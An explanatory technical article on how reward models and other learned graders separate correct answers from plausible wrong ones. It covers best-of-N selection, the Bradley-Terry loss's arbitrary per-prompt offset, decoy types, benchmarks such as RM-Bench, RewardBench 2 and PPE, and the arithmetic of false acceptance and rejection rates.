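# How reward models tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones

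## Learned graders and the problem of choosing among candidates

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Engineers use this variation by sampling, which means running the model many times on one prompt to collect candidate answers. The base rate is the share of candidates that are correct. For a single prompt, it is the chance that a new sample is correct. On a hard problem the base rate is low. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, a hundred attempts will produce about five correct solutions and ninety-five wrong ones, and someone still has to find the correct ones.

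Correct answers are easy to find when an exact check exists. A programmer can run unit tests on code, and a teacher with the answer key can compare final numbers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checks need problems whose solutions people already have. For other problems, developers train a second model to do the checking. A trained model that scores or judges answers is called a grader, and a reward model is a grader that gives one number for each prompt and answer. A grader normally works without the answer key, so it makes mistakes. A wrong candidate that a grader scores or judges as correct is called a decoy.

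### What people do with a score

The simplest way to use scores is best-of-N, in which a system samples N candidates, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied this to grade-school arithmetic, sampling 100 solutions to each test problem and returning the one a trained grader ranked highest. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning (further training on worked solutions) by about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have.

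Scores are also used to accept or reject answers. A company that wants clean training data may keep only the answers that score above some threshold, and a product may show no answer when the best score is poor. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies a version of this in which the answers to several hundred prompts are pooled and the top-scoring 30 percent are kept. This method compares answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt.

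Finally, developers use the score to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, the grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which developers maximise the score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r(x, y)/β), where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. If one answer scores β higher than another, its probability relative to the other therefore grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, even if it is a decoy.

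### Kinds of grader

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. Comparisons suit open-ended requests because, as Zhao notes, a rater may be sure which of two answers is better without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small linear layer attached, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number.

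A verifier learns from solutions labeled correct or incorrect. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator, sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem, labeled each solution by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the label. The verifier outputs the probability that a solution is correct. Later papers call such a grader an outcome reward model, and the training method has barely changed. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the same steps, and *HSRM* (2026) uses 64 sampled solutions per training problem, each with a binary label.

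Labels of this kind are easy to produce but contain errors. A solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still count as correct, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. Correct answers can also be marked wrong. In *HSRM*, an automatic rule first compared answers, and a language model with access to the true answer then rechecked the candidates the rule had not accepted. The recheck changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels, nearly all from "wrong" to "right". Because it focused on candidates the rule had rejected, it is weak evidence of how many wrong answers the rule accepted.

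One result from Cobbe and colleagues gives reason to doubt how much a verifier learns about correctness itself. They varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier may often use fairly coarse heuristics to tell one generator's solutions apart, rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly. If this conjecture holds, a wrong solution with the right surface features will score well.

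Step graders, also known as process reward models, score each step of a worked solution. Liu and colleagues explain that a step's label can mean either whether the step is itself correct or how often it leads to a correct final answer, which developers estimate by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. These labels can disagree because a correct step may not help solve the problem. The survey reports that step graders rank candidates better than outcome graders do, but show no advantage when used as the reward in reinforcement learning. It tentatively attributes this lack of advantage to the scarcity of step labels and the noisy graders that result.

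The last kind of grader writes a judgement before it scores. In the simplest version, a developer prompts an ordinary language model to act as a judge, explain its view and then give a verdict. A more specialised version writes out a step-by-step check of the solution, and its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". Lambert writes that these graders tend to do worse than conventional reward models on tests of reward models, whereas Liu and colleagues find in their survey that they generally do better but take more computation to run. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. The survey is about reasoning problems, where writing out the check gives the grader a chance to work through the problem, while Lambert's remark covers preference judgements of all sorts.

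### The Bradley-Terry loss and its free constant

Pairwise reward models take their loss from a model of paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a strength p_i greater than zero, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^(r_i), so that r_i can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_i). The probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))), which is the sigmoid function of the difference r_i − r_j. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the average over all labelled pairs of

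−log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were 102.0 and 100.5, the difference would still be 1.5 and the loss would still be about 0.20.

The general statement is just as short. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and define a new score r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

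r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = r(x, chosen) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected),

and the loss is the same for every pair. Zhao states this as a proposition and draws the consequence that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Statisticians knew the problem well before anyone trained a reward model. As the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) puts it, the scores are not identifiable unless one adds a constraint from outside.

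For example, a reward model might give prompt A's correct answer a score of 1.2 and a wrong answer 0.4, and give prompt B's correct answer 5.1 and a wrong answer 4.3. The gap is 0.8 in both cases, so the loss is the same for both pairs. Yet a threshold of 3 accepts both answers to B and rejects both answers to A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise notes that a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and that getting this probability requires a calibration step to convert the scores.

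Training on the score is less affected by shifts that depend only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that reward functions which differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal model under the penalised objective described above. Adding c(x) to the reward for every answer to prompt x multiplies each answer's weight by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

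Some losses fix the constant. A verifier's loss compares each prediction with a label of 0 or 1, so raising all the predictions for one prompt increases the loss on the wrong answers. Regression on human ratings also fixes the constant. The form of the loss determines this, not what the labels are about. Lambert notes that some researchers train on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution; this is still a Bradley-Terry model, so its scores have no fixed zero.

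A network has to output some number, so its scores include an offset for each prompt whether or not the loss requires one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this effect on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in scores from six open reward models, but almost none of the variation in human ratings of the same answers. Three of the six models were trained on ratings, so the pairwise loss can't be the whole explanation.

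The same paper also compares small models that differed only in whether the loss tied each prompt's average score to the average human rating. On HelpSteer, a related dataset, the larger model trained with this tie selected answers across prompts that people rated 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by the model trained without it. The model without the tie was slightly better at ordering two answers to the same prompt (76.1 against 75.3 percent). So a grader can be better at ranking answers to the same prompt but worse at selecting answers across prompts. The differences are small, but their direction was the same in every matched pair of training runs.

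Score thresholds are therefore unreliable. A threshold that kept 30 percent of answers on one half of HelpSteer kept between 26 and 35 percent on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept between 46 and 60 percent for five of the six models. Some of that increase may be justified, since the two datasets have different answers and raters, but a developer could not tell how much from the scores alone.

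### Why best-of-N ignores the scale

Best-of-N avoids this difficulty because it never compares scores across prompts. The constant doesn't affect which candidate it picks, and neither does applying any strictly increasing function to the scores, that is, one that always turns a higher score into a higher score. If three candidates for one prompt have raw scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, the third still scores highest after any such function is applied to all three.

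| Candidate | Raw score | Score plus 10 | e^score | Sigmoid of score | Share of total e^score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 11.0 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| C | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.18 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Candidate C wins in every column because each column keeps the scores in the same order, and best-of-N uses only that order. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of best-of-N, derives its results from the ranking of the scores alone, so they hold under any transformation that preserves the order.

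If a grader scores a wrong answer above every correct one, rescaling all the scores with the same strictly increasing function won't bring a correct answer to the top. To change the pick, an adjustment must reorder the candidates for that prompt, as a penalty on long answers can.

The entries in the last column of the table would sum to one even if A, B and C were all wrong, so C's entry does not mean that C has a 55 percent chance of being correct.

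The word "strictly" matters too, because capping every score at 2.0 would make B and C tie. Graders that answer with a rating digit often produce ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two commercial language models as judges and averaged ten sampled ratings per answer. One judge still gave tied scores to 27 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the other to 36 percent. When the top scores tie, another rule has to choose the winner.

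### A hundred candidates, five correct

In the example used from here on, a model has produced 100 candidates for one prompt. Five are correct and 95 are wrong, and whoever chooses among them sees only the candidates and their scores. Cobbe and colleagues also used 100 candidates, and one would expect a base rate of 5 percent on a problem near the edge of a model's ability.

If each sample has a 0.05 probability of being correct, independently of the others, then 100 samples will include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 percent, so sampling is hardly the bottleneck. Cobbe and colleagues use test@100 to mean the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 guesses. But a candidate chosen at random from the 100 is correct only 5 percent of the time. The grader and the rule for turning its scores into a decision determine how much of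 the gap between 5 and 99.4 percent a system closes.

Best-of-100 picks the candidate with the highest score, so it succeeds when one of the five correct candidates outscores all 95 wrong ones. Ordinary measures of a grader's accuracy can be poor predictors of whether this happens. One such measure is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong candidate, in which the grader scores the correct one higher. There are 5 × 95 = 475 such pairs. If the grader ranks one wrong candidate first, then the five correct ones, then the other 94 wrong ones, it orders 470 pairs properly, or 98.9 percent, but best-of-100 returns a wrong answer. A grader that ranks one correct candidate first and the other four last gets only 95 pairs right, or 20 percent, yet best-of-100 succeeds.

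Best-of-100 returns an answer even on a prompt where all 100 candidates are wrong, because some candidate always has the highest score. The ranking alone doesn't show whether any candidate is correct. Only the level of the scores could show that, and the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the level undetermined. A verifier's score is at least meant to be a probability, but if the top score is 0.9, someone still has to measure how often a candidate that ranks first out of 100 with that score is correct.

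## What plausible wrong answers look like and how well graders detect them

How often graders rank a wrong answer first depends partly on how closely the wrong answers resemble the correct ones. Researchers have collected or produced several kinds of wrong answers to test graders, and graders catch some kinds much more often than others.

### Where decoys come from

Many decoys are ordinary mistakes by the model that answers the prompts. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. The task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. GPT-4o wrote one solution that treats halves as a special case and another that calls Python's built-in round function. GPT-4o claimed that this function rounds halves away from zero, but it rounds them to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14. The second solution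 is short and tidy, and it fails only on some numbers that end in .5.

Test builders can also make a decoy by changing a small part of a correct answer. One RM-Bench prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. The correct answer explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the decoy is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the decoy 4.47.

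Planted errors of this sort may be easier to catch than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared factual errors that language models made on their own with errors they were instructed to make. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers were natural. A test set full of planted errors could therefore make a grader look better than it will be on real candidates.

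Polished style can also hide wrong content. In the Schrödinger example, a third answer repeats the entanglement error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, which makes the answer longer without fixing the error. This answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

A decoy can also be a good answer to a different prompt. If someone asks for the population of Georgia, meaning the country, an accurate figure for the American state is wrong, but a grader can't tell that from the answer alone. Malik and colleagues produced such decoys by having a language model rewrite prompts slightly, so that answers to the new prompts missed the point of the originals.

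The last kind is a correct final answer with faulty reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the method is invalid. Whether this counts as a decoy depends on whether the label covers the reasoning or only the final answer. RM-Bench labels math solutions by their final answers, so a grader that gave this one a low score would lose credit. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, describe the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where a model can guess the right option and attach meaningless reasoning. They try to limit it by discarding most prompts on which fewer than 10 percent of a model's answers were correct. But random guessing is right 25 percent of the time on a question with four options, so many lucky guesses could pass this filter.

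### Three measures of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which a grader scores the correct answer higher. A grader that guesses gets 50 percent. A harder test puts one correct answer among several wrong ones and counts a success only if the correct answer outscores all of them. With three wrong answers, a grader that guesses succeeds 25 percent of the time.

Selection accuracy is the share of prompts for which best-of-N returns a correct answer. It depends on the candidates as well as the grader. Random selection succeeds 5 percent of the time in the running example, but it would succeed 95 percent of the time if 95 of the 100 candidates were correct. A selection accuracy of 60 percent would be much better than random selection in the first case and much worse in the second.

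People easily confuse the first two measures. Suppose a grader has a pairwise accuracy of 76 percent and must pick one correct answer over three wrong ones. It succeeds only if the correct answer wins all three comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, it would succeed about 44 percent of the time (0.76³).

The three comparisons aren't independent, because the same correct answer appears in all of them. If its score is unusually high, it will probably beat all three wrong answers, and if its score is low, it may lose to several. Cubing pairwise accuracy therefore can't be right in general. A grader that scores at random has a pairwise accuracy of 50 percent, and 0.5³ is 12.5 percent, yet it picks the correct answer out of four 25 percent of the time.

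We can get a better estimate by assuming that the scores of wrong answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the scores of correct answers follow the same curve shifted up by d, and that all scores are independent. The difference between a correct and a wrong score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so pairwise accuracy is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 76 percent corresponds to d ≈ 1. A correct answer with score s outscores one wrong answer with probability Φ(s) and all three wrong answers with probability Φ(s)³. With d ≈ 1, averaging Φ(s)³ over the distribution of correct-answer scores gives about 55 percent.

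| Pairwise accuracy | One correct against three wrong, if comparisons were independent | One correct against three wrong, with bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 76% | 44% | 55% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% |

Without an assumption about the scores, a pairwise accuracy of 76 percent means the grader could rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones on anywhere from 28 to 76 percent of prompts. The share is 76 percent if the grader gets all three comparisons wrong on the same 24 percent of prompts and makes no other errors. It is 28 percent if the grader gets at most one comparison wrong per prompt, because the errors then spread over 3 × 24 = 72 percent of prompts.

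### RM-Bench and the effect of style

RM-Bench combines small changes in content with changes in style. Liu, Yao and colleagues collected more than 1,300 prompts on chat, code, math and safety, each with one correct and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a grader can't do well just by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. The exceptions are the harmful answers in the safety part, which came from an uncensored model. For code and math, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one answer that passed a correctness check and one that failed. For chat, they had it insert factual errors, which human annotators then verified.

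GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, bold type and other formatting. Each prompt therefore yields nine comparisons. For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the correct answer won on the following shares of chat prompts.

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed and formatted |
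|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: short | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct answer: detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Correct answer: detailed and formatted | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

This reward model picks the correct answer 84 percent of the time when both answers are short, but only 4 percent of the time when the correct answer is short and the wrong one is detailed. So it does detect the difference in content, but length affects its score far more.

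The benchmark averages the three cells on the diagonal into a "Normal" accuracy, the three below it into an "Easy" accuracy and the three above it into a "Hard" accuracy. At launch in October 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average of the reward models, at 70.1 percent. It scored 89.0 percent on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4 percent on math and 30.7 percent on code.

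High Hard accuracy doesn't prove that a grader recognises correct answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which got 69.4 percent on Hard but only 57.5 percent on Easy, as one would expect from a grader that favours short, plain answers. Normal accuracy is the fairest of the three measures of whether a grader detects errors, and comparing Hard and Easy accuracy shows how much style distorts its scores.

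RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. It mentions other biases that it doesn't measure, such as one reward model's strong preference for code without any explanation.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The earlier standard test was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. It uses pairs of answers, and a grader wins a pair if it gives the better answer the higher score. The pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning, and some of the worse answers have subtle but verifiable flaws, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. Liu, Yao and colleagues object that in many such pairs a strong model wrote the better answer and a weak model wrote the worse one, so a grader could win by recognising the strong model's style.

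RewardBench 2 puts one correct answer beside three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent of the prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. The benchmark has six parts:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether graders notice invented facts and other basic errors.
- Precise instruction following (160) uses requests with a checkable condition, such as "Answer without the letter u".
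- Math (183) runs from school geometry to college-level calculus.
- Safety (450) tests whether graders favour suitable refusals and suitable help.
- Focus (495) contains the off-topic answers described above.
- Ties (102) contains questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

On the Ties questions, the grader should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. For example, if "red" and "green" are correct and "brown" is wrong, a grader that scores them 3.5, 2.0 and 1.5 meets the first requirement but not the second, because red and green are 1.5 points apart while green and brown are only 0.5 apart. A model trained on these scores would gain more reward by changing its answer from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

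Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Some of this drop comes from the format rather than from harder decoys. Under the bell-curve assumption above, a grader with 90 percent pairwise accuracy finds the correct answer among four about 78 percent of the time, a 12-point drop with equally hard decoys. The 12-point figure depends on that assumption.

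Scores have risen since launch. In the paper's introduction, leading models score below 40 percent on precise instruction following and below 70 percent on math. In the revised version's results table, the top model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 66.3 percent on precise instruction following and 77.6 percent on math, and averages 84.1 percent across all six parts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, scores 89.8 percent on math. The general-purpose judges in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

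Graders' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of decoy. The Skywork model finds the on-topic answer 98.4 percent of the time in Focus, compared with 80.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini does better in math. A single average hides this difference, so a developer selecting math solutions should look at the math scores.

Malik and colleagues also found that an answer's score depends partly on which language model wrote it. They had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank answers from the language model it was built on, or from that model's close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. If this also holds for wrong answers, a reward model built on the answering model or a close relative will score that model's mistakes somewhat too high.

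### PPE and the mistakes of a single model

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to test graders on the kind of answers they would score in selection or training. One part uses human votes between pairs of answers. The other measures correctness, using five public tests with automatic checks: MMLU Pro for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for science, MBPP Plus for programming and IFEval for following instructions. The researchers used four language models to generate 32 answers per prompt. After filtering, they had 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers, each answer labeled correct or incorrect.

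All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model, so the wrong answers are that model's natural mistakes, and the grader can't use differences between models to spot them. The 32 answers can also be used to plot best-of-N curves, which show how selection accuracy changes as the number of candidates grows. To measure pairwise accuracy, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each prompt's answers.

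The best grader at launch in 2024, the reward model Athene-RM-70B, had an average pairwise accuracy of 69 percent. It scored 79 percent on MATH but only 59 percent on GPQA, where no grader in the comparison scored above 63 percent. Some of that difficulty may come from the labels. GPQA questions are multiple choice, so some answers labeled correct are presumably guesses with reasoning no better than that of the wrong answers. Even an excellent grader could not tell these apart without knowing the right option.

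The comparison also includes a baseline that picks the longer answer, which was right in 31 percent of pairs on the programming test. Ignoring ties, a rule that picks the shorter answer would have been right about 69 percent of the time, better than every grader in the table except one. Graders that favor long answers would do badly on this test, and several graders scored close to 50 percent or below it.

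The PPE and RewardBench 2 results don't directly show how a grader would do on the running example, which has a base rate of 5 percent. PPE leaves out the hardest prompts, and its 10 percent filter would normally remove this one. RewardBench 2 is even less like the running example, since one in four of its answers is correct.

### Near-miss agent runs

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search service or a booking system, and reading the results. Its trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Judging a trajectory is harder than judging a single answer, because a fluent final message may contradict a tool output from many steps earlier.

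*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. The two trajectories in each pair share a task and tools. The pairs cover four situations: requests the agent should refuse, tasks for which the tools are useless or missing, complex planning, and recovery from tool errors.

About 70 percent of the trajectories are natural runs by various models. The researchers made the rest by changing existing trajectories. Some changes follow fixed rules, such as dropping one of the user's conditions or repeating a failed tool call unchanged. For the closest decoys, a language model starts from one of the best trajectories and edits the agent's visible text but not the tool calls or outputs. The edited agent might follow a condition that the user has since changed, or give a shallower explanation of an error.

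Three language models scored each trajectory, and the researchers ranked the trajectories by median score. They dropped ambiguous cases and separately checked the direction of each preference. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs independently. For complex planning, the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each trajectory in a pair was equally likely to be chosen, this corresponds to agreement on about 86 percent of pairs. A grader therefore can't be expected to reach 100 percent accuracy.

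The best average accuracy was 69.96 percent, from the general language model Qwen-Plus, where guessing would get 50 percent. A conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters came close, with 69.21 percent. Accuracy also varied widely between types of task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best accuracy on refusals, 84.8 percent, but only 45.8 percent on the hard planning tasks with several user turns. There are only 73 pairs for those planning tasks, so guessing could easily score anywhere between about 39 and 61 percent, and GPT-5's result is consistent with guessing.

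Wang and colleagues found several patterns in the judges' errors. When the user changed a request partway through, judges often favoured the agent that had completed the original plan, which is like giving a good answer to a different prompt. Judges also favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly, and they gave credit for retrying a failed call even when the retry was identical and could not work. In each case, judges overrated a trajectory because of its visible activity.

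Accuracy also fell on long inputs. For general language models that read both trajectories together, it dropped steeply beyond 32,000 tokens, and some models fell below 50 percent. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because few pairs are that long, since the longest single trajectory has just under 30,000 tokens.

### How well benchmark scores predict results

Developers use benchmarks because trying every grader in full is impractical. They need to know whether the grader with the better score will select better answers or train a better model.

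There is good evidence that reward models with higher benchmark scores are better at selecting answers. Malik and colleagues had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, then used each of 113 reward models to choose the highest-scoring answer. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Liu, Yao and colleagues also found a positive relation for RM-Bench, but with only four reward models.

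A correlation of 0.87 is less useful than it sounds for choosing between two good reward models. The 113 reward models ranged from poor to strong, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. A benchmark could reliably separate the poor models from the strong ones and still rank the top five in the wrong order.

The relation is weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train the same starting model with 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The worst reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave similarly good results, close to the 60.3 that a comparable model reached with direct preference optimization.

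The match between the reward model and the model in training mattered more. When the two had different starting points, results dropped sharply, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed to improve the model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

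RM-Bench scores have a moderate correlation of 0.55 with the results of training, though the RM-Bench paper calls it strong. The p-value is 0.07, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 7 percent of the time if there were no relation. The calculation uses four reward models and three types of task. The same calculation for the first RewardBench gave 0.21 with a p-value of 0.51, so RM-Bench may be the better predictor, but the sample is too small to be confident.

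Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce less popular language models. People can prefer a wrong answer, so this is stronger evidence against RewardBench as a guide to popularity than as a guide to correctness.

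Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) challenge the current rankings most directly in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They collected answers to 1,000 prompts from a pool of 20 language models and had ten reward models score them. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they picked the ten pairs of answers on which the two disagreed most. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer in each pair was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9 percent of its cases. An older model from the same developers, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first with 91.6 percent.

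Luo and colleagues measured how often a reward model wins its sharpest disagreements with nine others, which are a tiny and unusual part of all the pairs it could score. The Skywork model's 24.9 percent therefore does not mean that it is worse than a coin toss in general. The ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50 percent, as they must if the two reward models in each comparison prefer opposite answers and one of them has to be right. Claude may also share some biases with the reward models that did well. Even so, the Skywork model leads on RewardBench 2 but lost most of these disagreements, in which its scores strongly favoured one answer. Best-of-N uses such scores to choose answers, so a developer should test a grader on high-scoring candidates from the model it will judge.

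## Accepting answers when most candidates are wrong

The simplest grader only accepts or rejects each candidate. Unit tests work this way, and so does any scoring grader once someone sets a threshold. The probability that an accepted answer is correct depends on the base rate p and the grader's two error rates. The false acceptance rate a is the share of wrong candidates that the grader accepts, and the false rejection rate b is the share of correct candidates that it rejects.

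Suppose a and b are both 0.1, so the grader accepts 90 percent of the correct candidates and rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones. In the running example, it accepts on average 4.5 of the 5 correct candidates and 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones. Only 32 percent of these 14 accepted candidates are correct.

In general, a random candidate is both correct and accepted with probability p(1 − b), and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

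p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

| Base rate p | False acceptance rate a | False rejection rate b | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8% |

Eliminating false rejections barely raises the share of accepted answers that are correct, while cutting false acceptances to a tenth of their original rate raises it from 32 to 83 percent. Odds make the reason clearer. Before grading, the odds that a candidate is correct are 5 to 95. Acceptance multiplies these odds by (1 − b)/a, which is 9 in the first row and 90 in the third. If b stays at 0.1, the grader can accept only about one in every 190 wrong answers for 90 percent of accepted answers to be correct.

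Some graders in use are far from that. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists error rates for five graders on PRMBench, a test of whether graders can tell correct solution steps from wrong ones. The last column below is the factor (1 − b)/a.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
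| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |

A factor of 2 would raise the share of correct answers in the running example from 5 percent to less than 10 percent. These rates are for single steps, and a grader may do better or worse on whole answers. GenPRM-7B has the lowest overall PRMBench score of the five because it rejects nearly half of the correct steps, but a step it accepts is as likely to be correct as one that GPT-4o accepts. Agrawal and colleagues partly attribute the high false acceptance rates to training data. In PRM800K, a public set of labeled solutions, 73.1 percent of the steps are correct but only 14.2 percent of the full solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps.

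### What more samples can fix

Consider a system that samples N candidates and returns one of the accepted ones at random. If the grader accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Write s for the probability that the grader accepts a single candidate, so s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. At least one of N candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and the one returned is then correct with probability p(1 − b)/s. Multiplying the two gives

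success = (p(1 − b)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula by imagining that the candidates arrive in random order. Choosing randomly among the accepted candidates is then the same as taking the first one that passes. The formula therefore also covers a system that stops sampling when a candidate passes or after N attempts.

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the probability of success approaches p(1 − b)/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table uses a base rate of 0.05.

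| Grader | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 4.5% | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| a = 0.1, b = 0 | 5% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| a = 0.01, b = 0.1 | 4.5% | 35% | 82% | 83% |
| a = 0, b = 0.9 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

With a hundred samples, the grader in the last row beats the one in the second row, even though it rejects nine of every ten correct answers and the second-row grader accepts them all. More sampling eventually produces a correct answer that the strict grader accepts. It can't help the lenient grader in the same way, because wrong answers among the new samples pass at the same rate as before.

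False rejections merely slow the search down only when the false acceptance rate, a, is zero. If a is 0.1, raising the false rejection rate, b, from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the accuracy ceiling from 32 to 21 percent, and drawing more samples can't make up the difference. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false rejections only slow the search, but their proofs cover only the cases where one of the two rates is zero.

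With few samples, false rejections can matter more. Iyengar studied a software agent that tried to fix reported bugs, with a language model estimating the probability that each fix was right. When the agent had only one attempt, accepting only fixes rated at least 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the grader rejected good fixes. Iyengar's method for choosing a threshold used none for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. The formula also shows that the loss from false acceptances, compared with a grader that never accepts a wrong answer, is at most N × a × (1 − p). If a is 0.001, the loss with ten samples is less than one percentage point.

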